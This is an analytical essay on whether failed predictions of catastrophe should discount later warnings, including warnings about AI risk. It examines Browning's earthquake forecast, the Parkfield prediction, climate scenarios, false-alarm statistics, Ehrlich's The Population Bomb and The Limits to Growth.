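# Failed predictions of doom and what they say about later warnings

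## What it means for a warning to fail

The argument from past failures holds that a new warning of catastrophe deserves less belief because earlier ones did not come true. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, a September 2026 editorial, opens with a warning about artificial intelligence (AI) from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The editors follow it immediately with a 2018 post by the climate activist Greta Thunberg and a 1970 forecast of mass starvation by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, and say they are not concerned.

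The argument that failed predictions of doom are a reason to doubt later warnings is much older than the worry about AI. The usual examples are Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer-modelling study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. Opponents of climate policy have long cited the two books, and skeptics of AI risk now cite them too. The dispute is about whether failed warnings make people stop listening, and whether they should. Neither question has a clear answer until "failed" is defined, and people use the word for four different cases: the warning was wrong, its date was wrong, it was a scenario whose assumptions did not hold, or people averted the harm.

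### Four ways a harm can fail to appear

Some warnings are simply wrong. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave even odds that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike near New Madrid, Missouri, within a couple of days of 2–3 December 1990. None did, and *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports that no earthquake as large as magnitude 6 occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

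One quiet week cannot refute a forecast of 50%. But Browning had also given roughly even odds to a great earthquake in Tokyo and a large one on the Hayward fault in California. An associate who had discussed it with him put the chance of at least one of the three at 87%, about the same as the chance of at least one head in three tosses of a fair coin (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). The same associate said Browning was virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north on or about that date, and that forecast failed outright. No more than a handful of seismologists had accepted the underlying theory beforehand, which held that peaks in the tidal load on the Earth's crust set off earthquakes on particular days.

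Other warnings are roughly right about the event but wrong about the date. Moderate earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about one every 22 years. From this pattern, the seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted in 1985 that the next would come by 1993, with 95% confidence according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). When 1993 ended without one, theirs became an expired prediction, meaning one whose date has passed. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004.

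The earthquake predicted for Parkfield, California, came in 2004, eleven years late, and seismologists disagree about how much credit the forecast deserves. *Comparison with the forecast*, from CISN, the network that monitors California's earthquakes, concedes that the timing was wrong but notes that the earthquake had the expected size and broke the expected stretch of fault. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the earthquake also differed in character from the one predicted, and that a simple null hypothesis, a baseline that doesn't use the theory being tested, would have been enough to expect it. Their objection also applies outside seismology. Someone who answers every missed date with "not yet" will eventually be right about any event that happens often enough, without having shown any skill.

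A warning's date can be wrong in this way only if it was a date for the harm itself. Critics often mistake a deadline for action for the date of the harm, as they did with Thunberg's post. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* explains that she was quoting the opening of an article about a speech by the Harvard atmospheric chemist James Anderson. The sentence she quoted says that, according to a top climate scientist, climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. The five years ran out in 2023, and the post went viral as a failed prediction. Snopes points out that neither the post nor the article said the extinction would happen in 2023. The claim may well be badly wrong, but the fact that people were still alive in 2024 does not show that it is.

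A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, without a claim that they will hold. RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions published in 2011, is now in the news, along with its successor SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next major UN assessment. They dropped emissions that high as implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

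By mid-May, President Trump had posted that experts had admitted their projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, Yandell (2026) replied that this was a regularly scheduled revision that partly reflects the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. After the climate talks late in the year, Trump similarly claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked" the earlier science. Yandell (2026) wrote in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* that it had not.

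Calling a warning "only a scenario" does not fully excuse it. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they require each one to be plausible, meaning that its chance of occurring is not negligible. A scenario can therefore fail this test on the day it appears. Critics said this about RCP8.5, and in 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow it. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate scientists Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) also explain that its designers meant it as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Many people instead presented it as "business as usual", the most likely outcome, which turned it into a forecast, and that forecast was wrong.

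Finally, people may avert a predicted harm by acting on the warning. The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and thought it deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. The reviewer recalls the biblical Jonah, whose warnings saved a city by moving it to repent.

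Anyone can use Jonas's defence, because a warner whose predicted catastrophe doesn't happen can always say that the warning worked. The defence therefore needs evidence that people acted and that their action could have made the difference. It also needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is harder to get. Hausfather and colleagues attempt one for warming. The average of the published scenarios without new climate policy gives about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the new medium scenario gives 2.8°C, so they credit policy and technology with avoiding about 0.7°C. Starting from RCP8.5 would have let them claim 1.7°C, but they reject that baseline because they think RCP8.5 was never the likely path. They also admit that the true baseline is unknowable. Their estimate suggests that policy and technology have partly averted the harm, though by how much is very uncertain.

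People can avert some kinds of harm but not others. Before the date Browning gave for an earthquake, Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance and the National Guards of two states held drills, none of which could have stopped an earthquake. Preparation can save lives and houses, but it doesn't change whether an earthquake or a tornado happens, so anyone can check afterwards whether the predicted event came. A response to a warning of famine, war or warming can change the event itself, which makes the warning harder to check. Most of the careful research on false alarms deals with weather, where checking is easy, while the argument from past failures mostly concerns harms that people can avert.

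### Hits, false alarms and misses

Forecasters score their warnings with a two-by-two table that records whether they issued a warning and whether the event happened. In an invented example, an agency decides on each of 1,000 days whether to warn of a dangerous storm. It issues 100 warnings, and storms follow 25 of them. Another 5 storms arrive without a warning.

| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
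| Warning | 25 (hits) | 75 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No warning | 5 (misses) | 895 (quiet days) | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen. A miss is a harmful event for which nobody gave a warning, or for which nobody heeded one (a forecaster's table leaves out the unheeded kind, since it records only what the agency issued). The false alarm ratio is the share of issued warnings that were false alarms:

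false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all warnings = 75 ÷ 100 = 0.75

The false alarm *rate*, by contrast, is the share of uneventful days on which the agency warned anyway, here 75 ÷ 970, or about 8%. The same agency thus looks poor on one measure and careful on the other. Even specialists can confuse the two terms. "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", a 2009 corrigendum, corrects that confusion in a 2007 article on false alarms and close calls, along with a two-by-two table that was laid out the wrong way round.

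An agency with a ratio of 0.75 can still give useful warnings, even though three out of four are false alarms. The chance of a storm is 25% after a warning and 5 in 900, or about 0.6%, without one. Whether to act on a warning depends on what is at stake. If preparation costs $1,000 and fully prevents the damage, heeding every warning pays when an unprepared household would lose more than $4,000 in a storm. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares warnings to fire insurance, which people don't consider a mistake just because their house did not burn down.

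The comparison covers warnings that state a chance, such as Coxon's. According to *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026), Coxon said that almost everyone at the two leading AI companies believes there is a decent chance that their systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If people are still here in 2030, that alone will not prove the chance was zero. No single outcome can refute such a warning, which protects it but also makes it hard to check.

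A table like this does not record why a warning failed. As of 1994, it would count the Parkfield prediction as a false alarm, along with a warning to a city that repented. A scenario does not belong in the table, since its designers never said the event would happen, but people who count failed warnings still have to decide how to treat it. Much of the disagreement about how many past warnings were false comes from these choices about classification.

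### Base rates and reference classes

A reference class is the group of past cases that someone compares a new case to. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that group. In the invented table, the reference class is 1,000 days and the base rate of storms is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

A low base rate can make a poor forecaster look brilliant or a good forecaster look foolish. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by Australian weather researchers, he forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, for a false alarm ratio of 72%, and he missed 23 tornadoes. Counting his thousands of correct "no tornado" forecasts, he scored 96.6%. A critic noticed that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

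Someone who dismisses every warning of catastrophe follows the same policy as that imaginary man. If catastrophes are rare, the policy will almost always turn out correct, but its record doesn't help anyone tell which warnings to worry about. It also misses every tornado. Finley had a worse score, but his forecasts were informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his "yes" forecasts and fewer than 1% of his "no" forecasts.

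The reference class is fairly obvious for tornadoes but not for a warning about AI, and writers who argue from past failures choose quite different ones. The editors of Issues & Insights group Coxon with predictions of famine and with President Carter's 1977 warning about oil reserves. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, starts from prophecies of war, including those of the British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization and of Hans Morgenthau, who believed in 1979 that the world was heading unavoidably for nuclear war. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, groups AI warnings with earlier computed forecasts, such as those of Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*. Each grouping reflects a real similarity, but none is uniquely correct, and a base rate depends on the grouping and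 on how its cases were chosen. If someone compiles a list by looking for failed prophecies, its success rate will be zero, whatever the true rate is.

### Three claims in one argument

People who cite past failures may be saying that the new warning is false, that the people giving it are unreliable, or that the public will stop listening. The September editorial mixes at least two of these claims. Its editors write that they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions from "experts", and much of their case rests on the doubt those quotation marks cast on the forecasters' expertise.

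Ehrlich's error about food bears on whether the new warning is false only if the two cases share something relevant, such as a mistaken assumption or a method that reliably exaggerates. If they share only an alarming conclusion, we are left with the base rate and the difficulties just described.

A warner's reliability should be judged on that person's own track record. Coxon did not write *The Population Bomb*, so its failure is not part of Coxon's record. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a more pointed complaint about the warners' own field, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. That is the right kind of evidence, but the direction of the errors matters too. A forecaster who is always too early and one who is always too late both score badly, but their records support opposite corrections.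 The record should also be complete, with failures as well as successes. The company that sold videos of Browning's earthquake forecast advertised a "truly incredible" list of earlier successes, including Mount St. Helens.

The claim that the public will stop listening is a psychological prediction about behaviour. Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for a fall in trust or protective action caused by earlier false alarms. The effect could be real even when the new warning is true and the people giving it have an excellent record. Shortly before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a resident in its path told a reporter that after so many false alarms people would "tune out" the one that counted. Mackie quotes the remark to show why the authorities worry. The National Weather Service took the danger seriously enough to ask people who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

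People can easily read disillusionment into figures that do not show it. Spence and colleagues record that State Farm, an insurer, received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before the date Browning had predicted and about 50 a day afterwards. The drop could reflect disillusionment, but it could equally be that frightened people had already bought their policies and the one day they feared was over. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the same people to the next warning and compare them with people who had never experienced a false alarm.

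## The Population Bomb: what Ehrlich predicted and what happened

At the start of 1968, Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known to biologists for his work on butterflies but almost unknown to anyone else. That May he published *The Population Bomb*, a cheap paperback that he and his wife Anne had written in a hurry, though only his name was on the cover. Readers ignored it at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. By 1971 it had sold more than two million copies, according to a retrospective in The Conversation. Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* and became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group in Washington.

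### What the book predicted

Ehrlich predicted in the prologue that during the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programs anyone began. He added that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

The hundreds of millions of starvation deaths that Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s would have been visible even in poor statistics. He estimated that 3.5 million people or more were already starving to death each year. Even 200 million deaths over the decade, the lowest reading of "hundreds of millions", would average 20 million a year, about 16.5 million more than his starting figure. With roughly 4 billion people alive in the mid-1970s, that is about 4 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, when the actual world death rate was about 12.

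Later in the book, he sounded less certain. If the optimists were right, he wrote, the existing misery would continue for perhaps two decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favored the pessimists and advised readers to plan on that assumption. Planning for the worst is sensible when the stakes are high, but in the prologue he had announced that the worst would happen.

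The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a war in Thailand leads to nuclear explosions off the American west coast, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends in a general nuclear war whose most intelligent survivors are cockroaches. In the "cheerful" one, the United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, and as many as half a billion people starve. Ehrlich challenged his readers to write a more optimistic version.

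Ehrlich's disclaimer covers the wars and the plagues, so critics who count the nuclear war as a failed prediction are misreading him. But it does not cover the famines, which appear in all three scenarios. He introduced the scenarios as the kinds of disasters that "will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades".

### The lines people quote

The famous opening of *The Population Bomb* circulates in two versions. Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off* and Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* both say it predicted that hundreds of millions would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s", and Edgy Optimist attributes this to the first edition. But a 1970 printing mentions only the 1970s, as does the passage a reviewer quoted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969). The longer wording must come from a later edition, which extended the prediction by ten years.

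Critics, including Bauch, also quote Ehrlich as saying that India could not possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980, but the claim came from Raymond Ewell, an expert whom Ehrlich quoted at length. Ewell thought India could manage it by 2000 and perhaps by 1990. Ehrlich plainly shared the pessimism, though. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". Bauch dates Indian self-sufficiency to some time in the 1970s, so Ehrlich's main mistake was doubting that it would ever happen.

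Some of the most extravagant claims attributed to Ehrlich come from outside the book. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* reports that he told a British audience that England would probably not exist in the year 2000. In the more widely quoted version, he said he would take even money on it, which is a slightly weaker claim. Both versions are other people's reports of a talk. Many lists of his predictions also include the death of the oceans, which comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 article in the magazine *Ramparts*. He wrote it as a story looking back from the future, so it belongs with the scenarios.

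Ehrlich's later books also mix possibilities with forecasts. In *The End of Affluence* (1974), as Bauch quotes it, he wrote that a situation had arisen that "could" lead to a billion or more people starving. In the same passage he wrongly forecast that before 1985 humanity "will" enter an age of scarcity, with many key minerals close to running out.

### What happened instead

Most of the population growth that worried Ehrlich happened. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* puts the world population at 3.5 billion in 1968 and 8.3 billion now. If it had kept doubling every 37 years, the rate Ehrlich gave for that time, it would be about 10.4 billion.

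The mass starvation Ehrlich predicted did not happen. Reason reports that the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and that life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73. Daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. Reason also reports that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, but the 2024 figure is the United Nations estimate for the whole world, so the fall in poorer countries was somewhat smaller. In 2024, well over 600 million people still did not get enough to eat.

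Famines still struck Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Real Population Bomb*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute for the book's 40th anniversary, acknowledges that famines since 1968 had killed millions. It argues that world food production falling behind population caused none of them, since production per person had risen by 26.5%. Edgy Optimist blames political turmoil, especially in Ethiopia. The toll was terrible but far below the hundreds of millions Ehrlich predicted, and most of these deaths do not support his theory that the world was running out of food.

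### What Ehrlich underrated

Ehrlich gave several pages to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America, though people often say he failed to see it coming. He thought the new grains had the best chance of any current program of reducing the coming famines, and that under good conditions they could at least double yields. He cited an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 crop year. Brown hoped they might bring about an agricultural revolution in Asia, and Ehrlich wrote, "I hope he is right."

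The plant pathologist William Paddock had warned that India was switching to Mexican wheat after very little testing, and that an unknown disease might destroy it. Ehrlich concluded that it was wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the new varieties had proved themselves, and that without population control they could only delay "the day of reckoning". He gave too little weight to the evidence against his prediction, and a reader in 1968 could have noticed this because Brown's figures were in the book.

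Ehrlich made a similar mistake about birth rates. He knew that population growth in industrial countries had slowed as families came to want fewer children, a shift called the demographic transition. But he thought it foolish to count on the same change in Asia, Africa and Latin America. He mocked people who greeted every dip in the birth rate as the end of the population explosion, comparing them to someone who takes a slightly warmer day in late December as a sign of spring.

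According to Bauch, world population growth peaked in the mid-1960s, just as Ehrlich was writing *The Population Bomb*. Reason reports that fertility is now below the replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman in more than half of all countries, which hold over two-thirds of the world's people. The United Nations projects that the population will peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

### The bet with Julian Simon

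In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep resources from becoming scarce. Ehrlich chose a basket of five metals worth $1,000: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay him the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

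basket's 1990 value in 1980 dollars = $1,000 − $576.07 = $423.93

The basket's real price had fallen about 58%, and Bauch notes that all five metals had become cheaper. The terms favored Ehrlich, because he could lose at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless, while Simon's potential loss had no limit.

Simon may have been lucky with the decade, however. In the 2010 paper *Luck or Skill?*, the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski applied the bet to ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. This makes Simon's win much weaker evidence that resources always get cheaper. But the finding doesn't support Ehrlich's reasoning. World population grew in every one of those decades, so population growth alone cannot explain why metals became more expensive in some and cheaper in others.

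Ehrlich responded in print that the bet had measured the wrong thing. The objection was fair, since the price of tungsten is a poor measure of famine or the state of the environment, but he had agreed to the test and picked the metals himself.

### How Ehrlich defended himself

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the scenarios a tactical error because readers had taken them for predictions, and admitted that their timing was badly off. But they maintained that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been in 1968. In 2015, Ehrlich said, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today" (Washington Examiner, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*). In a late interview, he said that he would now give some things a different emphasis, and that a scientist who still believes exactly what he said 50 years earlier must work in a pretty dull field (Stanford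 Woods Institute, *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science and speaking his mind*).

Ehrlich's defenses vary widely in quality. In January 2023, when critics attacked his *60 Minutes* interview, he tweeted that if he was always wrong then so was science, since his work had always gone through peer review. But peer review, in which other experts check work before publication, doesn't ensure that a forecast is correct. He also conceded that he had not predicted the Green Revolution, but pointed to chronic malnutrition as a sign that he had been essentially right, as Edgy Optimist recounts. Yet he had predicted a surge in deaths, and malnutrition was already killing people when he wrote. At his own figure of 3.5 million deaths a year, the total would not have reached even 200 million until 2025, 57 years after he wrote.

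A more serious defense of Ehrlich is that he was right about the danger and wrong about the date. The Washington Examiner objects to a *New York Times* report that called his predictions "premature", arguing that most of them were simply wrong. Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who led the Green Revolution, gave the defense some support when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. He said that the revolution, fully implemented, could provide enough food for the next three decades, but that its success would be temporary unless people curbed population growth. By about 2000, growth had slowed, but the world had over two billion more people than in 1970, and people were better fed.

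Ehrlich later said that humanity had not solved the population problem but had financed it with "a credit card issued by the atmosphere", according to a tribute issue by Population Connection (2026), formerly Zero Population Growth. Modern farming may have delayed its harmful effects, but that is a new claim, about climate and soil, and needs its own evidence.

Ehrlich could not defend himself by saying that his warning had averted the famine, because he had predicted in the prologue that mass starvation would come "in spite of any crash programs". Farmers had also begun planting the new grains before the book appeared. Bauch attributes the fall in fertility mainly to urbanization, basic education and wider social change, and very little to fear of overpopulation.

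Ehrlich's critics have their own overconfident account, in which human ingenuity always wins. The Daily Economy's *Dancing on the Tomb of Ehrlich’s Ideas* explains that Simon thought institutions mattered most, and his admirers take that to mean secure property rights and open markets. Edgy Optimist argues more carefully that forecasters chronically underestimate innovation, but concedes that nobody can rely on it.

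### Population alarm and forced sterilization

Browning's earthquake forecast cost the people who believed it some insurance premiums. The population alarm did far more harm, mostly to people who had no say in the matter.

During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, India sterilized more than 8 million people, about 6 million of them in 1976 alone. Nearly 2,000 men died from botched vasectomies, according to Bauch. Officials targeted the poor, prisoners and homeless men, and withheld health workers' salaries until they met their quotas. Some families could not get ration cards unless a member was sterilized. In China, Bauch counts over 100 million sterilizations and over 300 million abortions under the one-child policy, many of them forced. He also argues that these campaigns achieved little, since fertility also fell to very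 low levels in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

Ehrlich supported coercive population control. In the prologue, he called for population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In another passage, quoted by the Washington Examiner, he backed the sterilization of all Indian men with three or more children and wanted the United States to supply "helicopters, vehicles, and surgical instruments". He called this "coercion in a good cause".

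Other charges against Ehrlich are overstated. The Examiner traces the roots of India's program to this passage, but India had run an official birth control program since 1951, and Ehrlich himself reported that compulsory sterilization for fathers of three had already been discussed there. He repeated a British scientist's estimate that the job would take 1,000 surgeons eight years. The idea was Indian, and Ehrlich wanted Washington to push it. Bauch also says Ehrlich advised governments to put sterilizing chemicals in the water supply. Ehrlich described this as a plan that others often mentioned, and said it was not an option because nobody had developed a suitable drug. The proposal for compulsory sterilization of people with IQs below 90 comes from a fictional presidential board in one of his scenarios.

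It is harder to say how much the book contributed to what happened in India. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, published in *Nature*, the geographer Danny Dorling wrote that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Bauch thinks it unfair to hold him personally responsible, because he was one of many influential voices and the politicians gave the orders. The World Bank and President Lyndon Johnson's administration had also pressed India to control its population, and they had money and food aid as leverage, whereas Ehrlich had a bestselling book. It seems fair to blame him for making coercion respectable to American readers, but the Examiner gives no evidence that Indian officials were following his book.

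### The quarrel over his obituaries

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and obituaries were divided. Stanford remembered him as a giant of evolutionary biology, and Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) described him as a scientific crusader who believed scientists had a duty to speak out. The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* (2026) called him an apostle of population control, and Reason called him a reverse Cassandra, whose false prophecies people believed. Other writers used his death to criticize climate campaigners.

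The quarrel resumed after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal, published a tribute on 18 November that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Conservative and climate-skeptic sites attacked the tribute in articles such as *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (Bolt, 2026) and *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human* (Rotter, 2026). Rotter argued that Ehrlich should have said "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong" at some point in the last 25 years.

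The journalist Jerusalem Demsas made a more careful case in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026), published in the magazine *The Argument* on 3 December. She reports that the PNAS tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thinks Ehrlich's sterilization proposals deserved at least a paragraph alongside his butterfly research. She also compares the tribute with the journal's earlier retrospectives on Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman. Physicists confirmed in 2025 what Hawking had predicted about merging black holes in 1971, and researchers have found that most of Kahneman's classic results on risk hold up. She argues that a scientific journal honoring someone who made bold predictions ought to engage seriously with how they turned out.

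That argument is hard to answer, and Demsas credits Ehrlich with being specific enough to be proved wrong. Her headline is less fair. Ehrlich did important work on how butterflies and plants evolve together, and he wrote in *The Population Bomb* in 1968 that burning fossil fuels was strengthening the greenhouse effect, though he admitted he could not predict the overall result.

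## The Limits to Growth: scenarios remembered as forecasts

Critics usually mention *The Limits to Growth* alongside Ehrlich's prediction of famine, but it is harder to call a failed prediction because it explicitly stated that its scenarios were not predictions.

The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting of thirty people that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei instigated in Rome in April 1968. In 1970 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began studying for the club how population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution might limit growth, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) summarized the results for general readers. Dennis Meadows directed the project, and Donella Meadows worked on population. The book sold 12 million copies, according to *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (2012)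 by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, one of its harshest critics.

### How the model works

The team's computer model, World3, is a set of equations with about a hundred causal links. It starts with the world of 1900 and calculates forward to 2100, using the state of the world at each step to work out the next. More people means less food per person, for example, which raises the death rate. More factories produce more output, part of which goes into building still more factories, but they also use up resources. As resources run down, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting them and has less left to replace worn-out machines.

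The model is very coarse. It uses one resource to represent all metals and fuels and one pollutant to represent all long-lived toxic substances, and it does not divide the world into countries.

For the "standard run", the team assumed that human values and the way the world worked would stay much as they had been over the previous century, and that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. In this scenario, industry grows until it can no longer both obtain resources and maintain itself, then collapses. Farming follows, because it depends on industry for fertilizer and machinery. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die from lack of food and health care.

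Meadows and colleagues were deliberately vague about when this would happen. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, blurred the time axis and wrote that the exact timing was "not meaningful", claiming only that growth would end well before 2100. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) gives dates for the baseline run in the 1992 sequel, which used almost the same model. Food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and drops to about 5% of its peak by 2100, while population starts falling around 2035. The run was wrong about food, since people today have more calories on average than in the 1990s.

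The team then changed the model's assumptions to try to prevent the collapse. When they doubled the resources, pollution stopped growth instead. When they added recycling and cut pollution by three-quarters, the simulated world ran out of farmland. Doubling crop yields let industry grow so much that pollution rose again, and adding perfect birth control to all these changes still led to collapse before 2100. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that people could avoid collapse only by deliberately limiting the growth of population and industry.

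### Where the oil story comes from

The story that experts said oil would run out by the 1990s has a source in one of the book's tables, not in World3. The table estimates how long the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels would last.

The simplest estimate, *s*, is the number of years that reserves would last at the current rate of use. But use was growing. If the world now uses C barrels a year and use grows at a rate *r*, then total use over *t* years is C(e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r. Reserves are s × C barrels. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the formula in the book:

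t = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

For oil, the book lists 455 billion barrels of reserves, which would last 31 years at constant use, and a growth rate of 3.9% a year:

t = ln(0.039 × 31 + 1) ÷ 0.039 = ln(2.209) ÷ 0.039 ≈ 20.3 years

The authors repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, in case people found more:

t = ln(0.039 × 155 + 1) ÷ 0.039 = ln(7.045) ÷ 0.039 ≈ 50.1 years

The table in *The Limits to Growth* gives oil 20 or 50 years. Counting from 1970, oil would run out in 1990 or 2020, and critics remember the first date. The free-market blog MasterResource says the book calculated that oil and gas would be exhausted "by century's end", but reprints the whole table, including the column that gives oil 50 years. A *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* also misstates the reserves as 550 billion barrels.

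The arithmetic is correct, and it illustrates the point *The Limits to Growth* makes about exponential growth, that quintupling the reserves adds only 30 years. But the result depends heavily on *r*. If use grew by 1.5% a year instead of 3.9%, five times the reserves would last 80 years.

Known reserves are a poor measure of what is in the ground because they include only the deposits that companies have found and can extract profitably. They grow with exploration, better technology and higher prices. Lomborg reports that copper reserves were 280 million tons in 1970, that the world had since produced about 400 million tons, and that almost 700 million tons remained.

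He also says that *The Limits to Growth* predicted 12 of the 19 resources would run out before 2012. That is right for the column based on known reserves, but in the column that assumes five times those reserves, only gold and mercury would have run out by then. He writes that the book predicted gold would "certainly" be gone by 1999. That date comes from the fivefold column, but he added the certainty himself.

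By 2026 the dates in the fivefold column had also passed for eight of the 19 resources, all of which the world still produces: aluminum, copper, gold, mercury, natural gas, oil, silver and zinc.

### Was it a forecast?

In a 1995 column, reposted on her website in 2012, Donella Meadows (2012) replied to people who scoffed at the "failed predictions" of *The Limits to Growth*. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook had just written that the book projected the exhaustion of petroleum by the 1990s. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had gone further and said the book's thesis was that modern society would perish by the 1980s. Meadows answered that the book "makes no absolute predictions" and gives only "if, then" statements, some of them very optimistic, and noted that nobody accused her and her co-authors of being too cheerful.

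Her reply is completely right about Cato. It's mostly right about Easterbrook, since the 20-year figure for oil assumed no new discoveries and appeared next to a 50-year figure. Three pages after the formula, Meadows and colleagues warned that actual availability would depend on far more complicated factors, such as mining technology and substitution. But they had also introduced the figures as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth in use continued, and many readers will remember that phrase better than the caveat.

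*The Limits to Growth* says of the results from its World3 model that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". It compares their purpose to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing how high it will go. It says not to expect the real world to follow the graphs, especially after growth stops, because people would change their behavior in ways that the model leaves out.

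On the same page, though, *The Limits to Growth* concluded that the basic behavior of the world system is exponential growth "followed by collapse". Elsewhere it called a sudden decline in population and industry the "most probable result" of present trends, and said that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It said that it used optimistic estimates wherever there was doubt, so that the model would, if anything, overstate how long growth could last.

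Those are predictions, even with a condition attached, and the condition is very broad. *The Limits to Growth* argued that new technology would not be enough, so the prediction would cease to apply only if humanity deliberately decided to stop growing. Humanity has not made that decision. Meadows was therefore too quick to say that there were no absolute predictions, but her critics are wrong to say that the main one has failed, because it runs until about 2072.

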